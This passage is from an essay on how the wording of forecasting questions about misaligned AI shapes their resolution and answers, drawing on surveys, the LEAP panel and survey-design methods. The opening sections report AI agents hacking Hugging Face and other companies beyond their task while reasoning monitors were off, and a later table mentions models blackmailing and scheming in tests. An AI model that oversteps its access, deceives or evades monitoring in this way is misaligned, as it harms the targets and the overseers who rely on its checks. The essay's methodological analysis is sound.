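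Metaculus's negligence clause gives a failure to monitor as an example. OpenAI acknowledges that it wasn't running its monitors of the models' reasoning during these tests, and estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. A strict resolver would therefore exclude the breach. Another could count it, arguing that the behaviour resulted from training and that monitoring would only have caught it sooner.

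### What was public at the time

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the breach to its own tests. A resolver on 17 July would have known that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. If a criminal had sent the agent to attack Hugging Face, the agent would have been doing what its user wanted, so even the question about unauthorised access outside its designated environment had no clear answer yet.

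OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, which resolved that question as yes. The agents' motives were less clear. Alexander wrote soon afterwards that OpenAI hadn't released the information that would show whether the model "knew" it was doing wrong. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI also released excerpts from the agents' reasoning, in which some agents recognised that they were exceeding their task.

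The new findings about training made the breach more likely to count as misaligned power-seeking under Carlsmith's definition, while the new admission about monitoring made it less likely to count under the Metaculus wording that excludes negligence. A panel that resolved both questions on 31 July could reasonably have reversed both decisions a month later.

Later reports don't always agree on the facts either. Wheatley wrote in September that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until Hugging Face told it several weeks later. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. A question about whether a developer will detect its own system's misbehaviour could resolve either way, depending on which account the resolver used.

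Writers can reduce this problem by setting two deadlines, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. For example, the event might have to happen before the end of 2027, while evidence published by the end of June 2028 could still count. Recent cases suggest the gap should be at least several months. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after a newspaper asked for comment.

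The criteria also need a rule for incidents that remain unclear at the second deadline. If these resolve as no, the forecast partly measures whether incidents are disclosed. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance to an incident, and thinks that half of such incidents become public in time, should answer 15%. Cancelling the question would remove many of the cases in which a developer withheld evidence. A companion question about how likely such incidents are to become public would let readers separate the two estimates.

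## How far wording has been shown to move the answers

Test cases can show that two people classify the same event differently, but not how far their probabilities would move if the wording changed. To measure that, researchers have to give different wordings to comparable groups, or several wordings to the same people. A few surveys about AI have done this, though most were not designed to study misalignment.

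New wording can move an answer in three ways:

- **Changed event:** the wording covers different outcomes, so a careful forecaster should give a different number. LEAP's medians of 62% and 2% for a smaller and a much larger disaster are an example.
- **Changed reading:** forecasters picture a different event from the one the writer meant, or from the one other forecasters picture, as Ana and Ben did.
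- **Changed format:** the event and the reading stay the same, but people answer on a different scale, in a different order or after seeing different examples.

Of these three effects, only a change in how people read the question makes their answers differ because of definitions. The other two can still make two published results look like a disagreement between the people who gave them.

### A narrower event with a higher median

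*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the latest of three surveys of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered it. Its question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", quoted in the first section, had three versions, and each respondent received one at random.

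| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The version about control describes a narrower event. If humanity dies out because nobody can control advanced AI, AI advances have caused extinction. But AI advances could also cause extinction while the AI stays under control, for instance by helping terrorists design a virus. A single person who gave 5% to the broad event and 10% to the narrow one would be incoherent, like someone who sees a 5% chance of rain tomorrow and a 10% chance of rain tomorrow afternoon.

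No respondent made that mistake, because nobody saw both versions. But random assignment should give the groups similar beliefs, so the narrower event should have received the lower numbers. The published standard deviations, 23 and 26 percentage points, allow a rough check on whether chance explains the reversal. The standard error of the difference between the means is:

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

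The observed difference of 3.2 points is about 2.7 times as large, and a difference of that size would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 survey also produced medians of 5% and 10%, with only 149 and 162 respondents.

The effect is smaller than a doubled median suggests, because a median can jump when few people change their answers. Across the three versions, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The version about control must have the highest share, because it is the only one with a median of 10%. So the wording moved at most about a tenth of respondents across the 10% threshold.

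The wording may have changed how respondents read the question. Some may have taken the inability to control AI as given and estimated only how likely extinction would be after that. Others may have thought that people who can't control advanced AI are already disempowered, so the cause nearly guarantees the outcome. "Future AI advances" may have made some people think of ordinary technical progress.

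But respondents could also have understood the wording and still rated the narrower event more likely because it is more vivid. This would be an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people often judge a detailed scenario more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. The survey can't separate these explanations because nobody asked respondents what they had pictured.

Whatever the mixture of effects, together they must have moved the average by at least 3.2 points, because the change of event pulled the other way. If respondents attributed 4 points of their average to catastrophes in which AI stays under control, the other effects would have had to add about 7. Dividing one median by the other also can't give the share of AI risk that comes from loss of control, because the result would be 200%.

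The mean answer was 1.8 points lower in the version with a deadline than in the version without one, as expected if some people think a catastrophe will come only after a century. With a standard error of 1.1 points, this difference could be due to chance. The standard deviation barely changed, from 23 to 22.2 points. If much of the spread had come from respondents assuming very different deadlines, stating one should have brought their answers closer together.

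The wording about control did not bring the answers closer together either. The middle half of the answers to that version spanned 29 percentage points, compared with 19 for the broad version. Respondents may have read "inability to control" in more ways, or disagreed more about control than about AI risk in general.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a more general question. Grace and colleagues told them to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity. "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" received a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. That mean is surprisingly low, since the question assumed very capable AI and covered any extremely bad outcome. The format may have lowered it, because respondents had to take each point from a better outcome. But the same question had a mean of 14% in 2022, close to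 that year's 15.7% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

Wording can also affect who answers. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part, partly because some of them told respondents to assume that such machines will be built. If many sceptics did the same, the answers to every version would have been higher, and comparing versions wouldn't reveal this. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of non-response bias and found none that would have made a large difference.

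### Tasks and occupations

The same survey found a much larger gap in forecasts of full automation. One randomly chosen group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when they could do the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

In all three AI Impacts surveys, the forecasts for tasks and for occupations were more than 60 years apart. This is odd, because an occupation seems to consist of tasks, and a machine that can do everything a surgeon does can presumably do surgery.

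Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got different answers, but their possible explanations include all three kinds of effect. Only the group asked about tasks was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which changes the event. Some respondents may have read the questions differently, thinking of physical work only if the question mentioned "occupations", or assuming that the event required employers to adopt the machines, although the instructions said to consider feasibility. The occupations group had also just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off.

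Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but when two versions of a question differ in several ways, it can't show which difference moved the answers. This would happen if a writer replaced "AI" with "misaligned AI", added a deadline and moved the question to the end of the survey.

Sometimes a change of definition has no visible effect. Grace and colleagues gave respondents one of two definitions of AI safety research and asked how much society should prioritize it. One definition listed four examples, such as making algorithms easier to interpret. The other added a fifth, about reducing bias in AI models. Among 1,329 respondents, the difference was negligible (0.03 standard deviations, *p* = 0.56). This should modestly reassure writers who worry about every example in a definition, though respondents may have had a general attitude to safety research that didn't depend on the list.

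### Two questions for the same researchers

Most of AI Impacts' respondents were not specialists in AI risk. Specialists might read such questions more uniformly. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied.

Both questions were about the chance that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

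Everyone received both questions, so there was no random assignment. The comparison shows how the same people distinguished two events, neither of which includes the other. One respondent gave 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, explaining that technical research is necessary but far from sufficient. Another gave the first question a slightly higher number, because technical research could also prevent AI disasters that don't involve misalignment. Both answers are coherent, so much of the gap may come from the difference between the two events.

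In the comments, four respondents also explained how they had read a question and estimated what they would have answered if they had read it differently.

| Question | Reading used | Answer | Other reading | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers' intentions | Includes futures that fall short because AI never becomes capable enough | 50% | A narrow reading without such cases | About 15% |
| Deployers' intentions | AI does things that are systematically bad for the future | 56% | Literally, AI doesn't do what its deployers wanted | About 38% |
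| Deployers' intentions | A disaster is unintended even if its deployers didn't care what happened | 96% | Such a disaster doesn't count as unintended | About 85% |
| Safety research | Research done before anyone builds human-level AI, which its builders may ignore | 15% | Research that is part of building it | About 30% |

Each row describes one person with fixed beliefs, so the differences come only from how they read the question. The differences range from 11 to 35 percentage points, and all four exceed the 10-point gap between the medians of Bensinger's two questions. A fifth respondent, who answered 70% to the question about intentions, thought the answer depended a lot on whether "wanted" meant people's current values or the values they would hold after reflection.

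The third row covers deployers who know the danger and go ahead anyway, a case that Carlsmith and Manifold resolve differently. The first row covers AI systems that are too weak, which few writers would think to exclude. A system too weak to cure a disease has, in a sense, failed to do what its deployers wanted, and the future is worse for it. A reader who counts such failures as misalignment will give a high number even if they don't expect any system to turn against its users.

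These comments come from people who noticed an ambiguity and quantified it, so they can't show how much differences in reading affected the other 40 answers. Such differences also can't easily explain the whole spread. One respondent gave about 2% to both questions while putting the chance that humans develop human-level AI at 94%. Another gave 98% and 96%. None of the changes in the table is large enough to bring those two respondents' answers close together.

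### Percentages and odds

Changes in format can have much larger effects than any of these. Alongside its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the same long-term risks. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate was 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

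The institute then surveyed people from the same group using a different format. It showed them ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants filled in the missing number in "1 in X". The median was now 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

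Since 2% is 1 in 50, the estimate for AI had fallen by a factor of 600,000. The question still concerned human extinction by 2100, and nobody had given participants a new argument about AI. The ratio between the two risks hardly changed, with the median for AI at 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second. Participants seem to have had a rough idea of how the risks compared, but not of how large either was.

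The same people answered first in percentages and then in odds, rather than being randomly assigned to one format, and the second format also added examples. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or odds, each with or without examples.

The choice of examples probably matters. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the institute removed the lowest examples in later work, several participants chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been copying it, or they may have wanted to say "extremely unlikely" and used whatever number expressed that. Karger also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic and then suggested 15%.

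Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the same interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. So it would be hasty to conclude either that the examples distorted an accurate public estimate of 2% or that they corrected an inaccurate one.

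Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried this on experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues think something similar could affect AI researchers to some extent, but doubt it would lower their answers so drastically. Their respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, and they probably rely less on examples.

However, even experts' answers change with milder changes of format. In the AI Impacts survey, a randomly assigned half of the respondents gave the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task within a certain number of years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% date was 34 years away for the first group and 17 years away for the second. Both groups had the same definition, so the difference is no evidence that researchers disagree about what the milestone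 means. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

Forecasts about misaligned AI are particularly prone to such effects because they often concern small probabilities that nobody can check for decades. If one survey collects percentages and another collects odds, their results may differ greatly even if both use the same definition of misalignment.

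### LEAP's 23%

In November 2025, a dispute about the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel showed that what looks like a change in a question's format can also change the event being forecast. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), originally stated that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid progress" scenario. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer.

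The experts hadn't been asked for that chance. They had predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" at the end of 2030, when picking the best match from slow, moderate and rapid progress. A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the discrepancy. A fuller account came from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which distinguishes three questions:

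1. How likely is it that progress will be rapid?
2. How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
3. What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Answers to the first two differ if the panel can be wrong. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

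0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

The third question, which is the one LEAP used, asks what share of panellists will choose "rapid", rather than how probable rapid progress is. Suppose another expert, Goran, also gives rapid progress a 23% chance. He expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. LEAP scores the answers by squared error, which rewards predicting the average, so his best answer is 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 26%. If LEAP scored by absolute error, which rewards predicting the median, his best answer would be 10%, even though his belief about AI would be the same.

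An answer of 50% is even harder to interpret. It could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and expects the panel to agree afterwards on whether it happened, or from someone who is certain how AI will develop but expects half the panel to misjudge it.

Some respondents also misread the question, including David Mathers, a superforecaster, who admitted it. As titotal points out, the question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what to estimate. If Mathers gave a probability of rapid progress while others predicted a share of votes, some of the spread in their answers is definitional. Nobody knows how many people made the same mistake, so the original data can't be corrected for it.

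The institute corrected the report and its announcement. *Introducing LEAP* now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. But the institute defended the question itself on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote gives a result that forecasts can be scored against. Karger gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's prediction of what his peers will say is still useful, and researchers can reward him if he is right. Karger also argued that the problem didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the problem didn't invalidate the rest of the report.

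Karger's defence explains why a researcher might want the vote, but not why readers should treat it as a probability of rapid progress. titotal proposes asking for that probability directly, then adding scorable questions about the panel. The same advice applies to misalignment. If experts predict that 30% of a future panel will say humans have lost control of AI, they haven't given a 30% chance of loss of control. They may be nearly certain that a minority of the panel will always say so.

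Bouchard also objected that the three scenarios gave no option to respondents who expected less progress than the slow one. That scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers futures slower than the slow scenario, and that some people had taken the opposite view, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Those people may have held different beliefs about what AI could do at the time, or they may have read the scenario differently because they disagreed about how reliably a system must do something before it counts as able to do it.

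### Testing the word "misaligned"

None of these comparisons randomly varied the word "misaligned". AI Impacts varied a phrase about control, and Bensinger's question described deployers' intentions. The comparisons show that wording can substantially change answers about AI risk, but we can't use them to work out how much to adjust a forecast about misaligned AI for its wording, or whether people would react more strongly to "misaligned" than to "rogue" or "autonomous".

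An experiment could keep the outcome, the deadline and the answer format fixed, and give each forecaster one of three causes at random:

- "AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050."
- "Misaligned AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050."
- "AI pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend causes the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050."

The second version should receive a lower average than the first, because it covers fewer events. If the third spells out what the writer means by "misaligned", a difference between the second and third would suggest that forecasters had read the word differently. The spread of answers also matters, because broad and narrow readings of "misaligned" could cancel out, leaving the average unchanged while individual answers lie further apart.

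Such an experiment needs more people than most expert panels have. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, close to those in the AI Impacts survey, the smallest difference in averages that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting (at the usual 5% significance level) is about:

2.8 × 25 × √(2 / *n*)

LEAP could provide roughly 150 people per group by splitting its 300 or so experts in two, and the smallest difference it could then detect is 8 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 390 people per group, and detecting the 3.2-point difference in the AI Impacts survey would take nearly 1,000. Bensinger's 44 respondents, divided in half, could have revealed only a difference of at least about 21 points. Finding no effect in a small panel therefore doesn't show that the wording leaves the answers unchanged. A LEAP author says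 that the project includes tests of framing and that results will follow.

Giving every version to the same people would require fewer participants, but they would notice the changes and might adjust their answers to look consistent. A researcher can avoid this problem with language models by asking each version in a fresh session, where the model has no memory of the others. Models that forecast for dashboards such as AIRO would be convenient subjects.

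Related work shows that language models can be sensitive to wording. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, a 2026 study, had six language models stand in for respondents to three questions from a US election survey, and varied the prompts in 600 ways. The framing of the question accounted for 2.5 times as much of the variation in answers as any other feature of the prompt. Simulated supporters of the two parties still differed in the expected direction under 95%, 95% and 83% of the prompts for the three questions.

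Those models were imitating voters rather than forecasting, so the result may not carry over to probabilities of catastrophe. A model might also react to "misaligned" quite differently from a person, because it has been trained on far more of the research literature in which the word has a technical meaning. Researchers could use models to find cheaply which rewordings are worth testing, and then test those on people.

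## Finding out what forecasters took the question to mean

Anyone who wants to interpret the spread in forecasters' answers has to find out how each forecaster read the question. Asking them whether it was clear helps little, because people who misread a question rarely notice. Martin (2006), in *Vignettes and Respondent Debriefings for Questionnaire Design and Evaluation*, describes tests of survey questions at the US Census Bureau and elsewhere. In one study, respondents' confidence was uncorrelated with whether they classified jobs as the survey did. In another, people who misread which period an income question covered were more confident than those who read it correctly, probably because they had turned it into a question they could answer.

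### Experts with different concepts of AI

Even specialists may bring different concepts to the same question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those contacted. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think future systems will have no goals of their own and that humans can always switch off a system that behaves badly. People in the second saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

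The phrase "misaligned AI" could make someone in the first cluster think of faulty software and someone in the second think of a system that resists its makers. Some written comments suggest such differences. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent answered that the pressing risk was "evil corporations" using AI unethically. Another said the misconception was that the risk comes from rogue AI, and that it actually comes from slow structural harms such as fake news and inequality. But the clusters consist of beliefs about what AI will be like, so they differ partly in belief and not only in definition. For example, someone can understand what "an AI with its own goals" means and still think nobody will ever build one.

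Field also asked how well respondents knew some terms from AI safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low. Among those who knew the term, 29% thought future AI systems will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

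The survey doesn't show whether people who don't know the vocabulary read questions about AI risk differently. Only 37% of respondents knew the term even slightly, but 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so at least 14% accepted something close to the idea without knowing its name. People who know the term may give different forecasts because the arguments convinced them, or because they were already worried and went looking for arguments. To find out whether they also read the question differently, a researcher has to ask them which events they would count.

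### Test cases for forecasters

A question writer can use test cases to learn how forecasters read a question, as well as to check before launch whether resolvers agree. No forecaster's answer to a test case is wrong, because the aim is to learn what each one had in mind.

1. Forecasters submit their probabilities before they see any cases, so that the cases can't influence the forecasts.
2. The organiser shows them the question again, followed by ten or more short cases in random order.
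3. Each forecaster marks the cases that would have made the question resolve yes, as they understood it when they made the forecast.
4. The organiser compares the answers for each pair of forecasters.

Suppose Ana and Ben, from the first section, classify ten catastrophes. In four, an AI system seizes power against its developer's wishes. In three others, AI doesn't seize power but causes a disaster that its developer didn't intend, such as the failure of electricity grids in midwinter. In the last three, AI does what its developer wanted, for instance when it is used as a weapon. Ben counts the first seven as cases of misaligned AI, and Ana counts only the first four.

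| | Ana counts it | Ana rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ben counts it** | 4 | 3 |
| **Ben rejects it** | 0 | 3 |

They agree on seven cases out of ten, or 0.70. Two people could reach some of that agreement by chance, even if they ignored the descriptions and said yes at random as often as Ana and Ben do. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

chance agreement = 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

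kappa = (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The organiser should also check whether one person's definition is broader than the other's. Here Ben counts all three disputed cases and Ana rejects them, so Ben's definition is broader. If Ben had counted two of them and Ana the third, kappa would be almost the same, at 0.40, but neither definition would include the other. Switching to a broader definition can raise a forecaster's probability but not lower it, while switching between definitions that only partly overlap can move it either way.

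Three disagreements are weak evidence, though. If each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, while six would do so only about 3% of the time. Kappa also depends on which cases the organiser chooses. Ten extra cases that both Ana and Ben reject would raise it from 0.44 to 0.63 without changing either definition. Kappa can therefore be used to compare pairs who classified the same cases, but not to compare different studies.

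The method comes from survey research, where its best-known form is the anchoring vignette. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, developed it because people use the same answer scale in different ways. Respondents in China and Mexico rated how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, from "No say at all" to "Unlimited say", and then rated five invented people on the same scale. One of them, Moses, lacks clean drinking water, can't vote and feels that nobody in government cares.

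In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexicans, who had recently voted a ruling party out of office. King and colleagues then replaced each person's self-rating with its position relative to that person's ratings of the invented people, and the order of the two countries reversed. About 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves as having less say than Moses, one of the invented people.

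This correction assumes that respondents use the scale in the same way for the invented people as for themselves, and that they all understand each description in the same way. King and colleagues correct for differences in how people use answers such as "a lot of say", but they assume that everyone understands the question itself in the same way. Forecasters may not share an understanding of a question about misalignment, so test cases for them use shared examples without the correction. Ben's classifications alone are therefore not enough to convert his 40% into an answer to Ana's question.

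The Census Bureau's use of vignettes is a closer precedent. In 1988, about 2,300 respondents to its employment survey decided whether invented people should count as working. Martin reports that 38% counted a hospital volunteer, whom the survey excludes, and only half counted a woman doing unpaid accounts for her husband's business, whom it includes. The bureau later tested a question about "working for pay (or profit)". In a 1991 comparison, 37% counted the volunteer after the old question and only 4% after the new one. But the share who counted the unpaid accountant fell from 46% to 29%, so the new wording made that misreading more common. Writers who replace "misaligned" with a plainer phrase should rerun all their test cases, including those that forecasters read as intended the first time.

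The respondents differed mainly in how broadly they defined work. If a single dimension like this explains all the answers, an organiser can rank people from narrow to broad by counting their yes answers. This is less likely to work for misalignment, because forecasters may differ over whose intentions count, what role AI must play, and other things. Two forecasters could each count five of the same ten cases as misalignment without agreeing on any of them.

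Most respondents will answer test cases. In the 1988 survey, fewer than 3% failed to answer any given case. But small details can affect the answers. More people counted a woman preparing a room for an antique shop as working when the previous case described someone donating blood for money. Respondents were also more likely to count the unpaid accountant as working when the accountant was named Amy rather than Joe. In a case about AI, naming a well-known company could have a similar effect.

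A more serious problem is that a case can lead forecasters to settle on a definition they didn't have when they made their forecasts. If Ana hadn't thought about electricity grids before seeing the case, she has to decide on the spot whether it counts. Disagreement about a case also makes little difference to the forecasts if both forecasters think the event it describes is very unlikely.

### Restating the question and thinking aloud

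Interviews can uncover readings that no organiser would think to include in a list of cases.

1. The interviewer chooses forecasters with high, middling and low probabilities.
2. Each forecaster reads the question and answers it while saying aloud everything that comes to mind.
3. The forecaster restates the question in their own words, preferably without looking at it.
4. The interviewer asks about particular words and examples.

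The order matters because an interviewer who asks "Why do you call that misaligned?" halfway through may hear a definition the forecaster has just invented. *Thinking-aloud methodology applied to health questionnaire development and validation*, a 2026 review, traces the second step to work by Ericsson and Simon in 1984. They wanted people to report their thoughts without explaining or justifying them, because explanations could bring up other memories and distort the sequence of thought.

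*Using cognitive interviewing to bridge the intent‐interpretation gap*, a study of nutrition surveys in India, used the prompt "Can you tell me what I have just asked you?" for the third step. The superforecaster David Mathers misread LEAP's question about rapid progress, and this prompt would probably have caught his mistake. It works less well if the forecaster just repeats the word "misaligned".

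The fourth step works best with specific questions. In research that Martin reviews, asking people to "tell me more" or to say how clear a phrase had been produced little, but asking whether they would include bacon or hot dogs as red meat revealed misreadings straight away. For a forecast, "Did you include disasters in which the AI followed orders?" is therefore better than "Was 'misaligned' clear?"

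Interviewers can also change one detail of an example at a time to see which changes alter a forecaster's answer, and so what the forecaster's definition depends on. Gerber, a researcher whose work Martin describes, asked whether Mary lives with her friend Helen if Mary came for a few days but has stayed five months and still keeps her packed suitcases by the front door. Gerber then varied the length of the stay. An interviewer could do the same with an AI agent that deletes a hospital's records, first supposing that the developer had known of the risk and then that a user had asked for the deletion.

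The main drawback of interviews is the time they take. In an Icelandic study, *Translation and cross-cultural adaptation of the European Health Literacy Survey Questionnaire, HLS-EU-Q16*, they averaged 25 minutes. Interviewing 300 experts at that length would take 125 hours, so most organisers would settle for 20 or so people. That is enough to discover a reading but not to estimate how common it is. A sensible plan is to hold a few interviews first, then turn the readings they reveal into test cases for everyone.

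Interviewers can also influence the answers. *Bridging language barriers in developing valid health policy research tools* mentions criticisms of the artificial conditions and the interviewer's subjectivity. If an interviewer asks "So you were thinking of a takeover?", a forecaster who had nothing definite in mind may agree. Memory is also a problem. The researcher William Belson had interviewers return to survey respondents the next day and keep each one focused on how they had understood the question "yesterday". After several weeks in a tournament, a forecaster may have forgotten their first reading.

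Language models might reduce the cost of interviewing forecasters. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) discusses models that tailor follow-up questions to each respondent in large web surveys, but notes that researchers lack a systematic understanding of how well this works for different types of question. *More Parameters Than Populations* (2025), a review of language models in survey research, describes testing questionnaires with simulated interviews in which a model plays the respondent. These may help a writer find unclear phrases before the question opens, but they can't reveal what an actual forecaster was thinking.

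### Coding rationales

Tournaments often have written rationales already, so an organiser can look for readings in them without contacting anybody.

1. A coder splits each rationale into separate reasons.
2. The coder marks each reason as being about meaning, the world or both. A reason is about meaning if it depends on how the question defines an event, and about the world if it concerns what will happen.
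3. The coder notes whether the reason raises or lowers the probability.
4. A second coder repeats the work independently, and the organiser calculates kappa for the two sets of codes.

A 2026 forecast by the company FutureSearch is a good example because its rationale openly discusses the question's wording. The question was whether AI will fall so far "out of alignment with human needs and goals" between 2026 and 2046 that it does measurable damage to society at a systemic level. FutureSearch put the probability at 59%. The table shows how a coder might mark the main reasons.

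| Reason | Code | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The definition includes deliberate misuse, concentration of power and democratic erosion | Meaning | Raises it |
| Models have blackmailed people in simulations and schemed in tests | World | Raises it |
| Documented AI incidents rose sharply between 2024 and 2025 | World | Raises it |
| The harm must be "directly attributable to misalignment", and people may blame something else | Both | Lowers it |
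| The question resolves no if AI remains "broadly beneficial", and AI will probably bring large benefits | Both | Lowers it |
| Researchers, governments and international bodies must broadly agree, which they rarely do | Both | Lowers it |
| Laws and international commitments may help to manage the risks | World | Lowers it |

FutureSearch says its 59% forecast is high compared with forecasts of extinction or loss of control because the question uses an "unusually expansive definition of misalignment". Someone who saw only the number might conclude that FutureSearch expects AI systems to turn against people. Other parts of the wording, the clauses on attribution, benefits and consensus, lower the forecast. FutureSearch doesn't quantify these effects in its rationale, so a coder can't work out what the forecast would have been under a narrower definition or without those clauses.

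Coding a rationale can also reveal a reading of the question that changes partway through. FutureSearch first lists deliberate misuse as part of the definition. Later it argues for a lower probability because people may describe future harms as "human misuse" rather than an alignment failure. Under that definition, though, a harm described as misuse should still count. FutureSearch may have expected the resolver to fall back on the ordinary meaning of "misalignment", or the rationale may be inconsistent.

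Some reasons are hard to code. For example, some LEAP panellists argue that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. That argument depends on both the facts and what counts as a cause. Coding it as "both" is accurate, but leaves the organiser with little idea of how much comes from the definition.

The main weakness of this method is that people don't write down what seems obvious to them. Ana probably wouldn't think to explain that she counts only seizures of power, because to her that is what "misaligned AI" means. Her rationale would discuss only whether a seizure is likely, and a coder would mark every reason as being about the world. A rationale can therefore show that a definition affected a forecast, but one that doesn't discuss meaning doesn't show that its author understood the question as everyone else did.

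Coding hundreds of rationales by hand is slow, so organisers may prefer to use a language model. *More Parameters Than Populations* lists text classification among the three main applications of language models in survey research. Field used Claude to extract the main objections to AI risk from 42 expert interviews, then reworded the top nine as statements for the survey. A few mistakes by the model would do limited harm there, because respondents answered the finished statements for themselves. Such mistakes matter more when an organiser wants to report what share of forecasters' reasons concern the meaning of the question.

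Before relying on a model to code whether forecasters' reasons are about meaning or about the world, the organiser should have two people code perhaps 100 reasons and compare the model's codes with theirs. Overall agreement isn't enough, because if 90 of the 100 reasons are about the world, a model that never codes a reason as "meaning" will still agree with the human coders 90% of the time, though its kappa will be zero. Running the model twice doesn't solve this, since it can make the same mistake both times. The model may also apply a more technical sense of "misaligned" than the forecaster did. If the forecasters are language models, the coding model may share their assumptions and miss them.

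### Discussion between rounds

Forecasters can also find out from one another that they have read a question differently. The IDEA protocol, named after its steps, gives them a structured way to do so:

1. Investigate: each forecaster studies the question and privately gives a first estimate.
2. Discuss: a facilitator shows the group its anonymous estimates, and the members compare their interpretations and evidence.
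3. Estimate: each forecaster privately gives a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

The group doesn't have to reach consensus. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues*, which applied the protocol to AI and national security, participants aimed for a shared understanding of technical terms but scored anonymously to limit group pressure.

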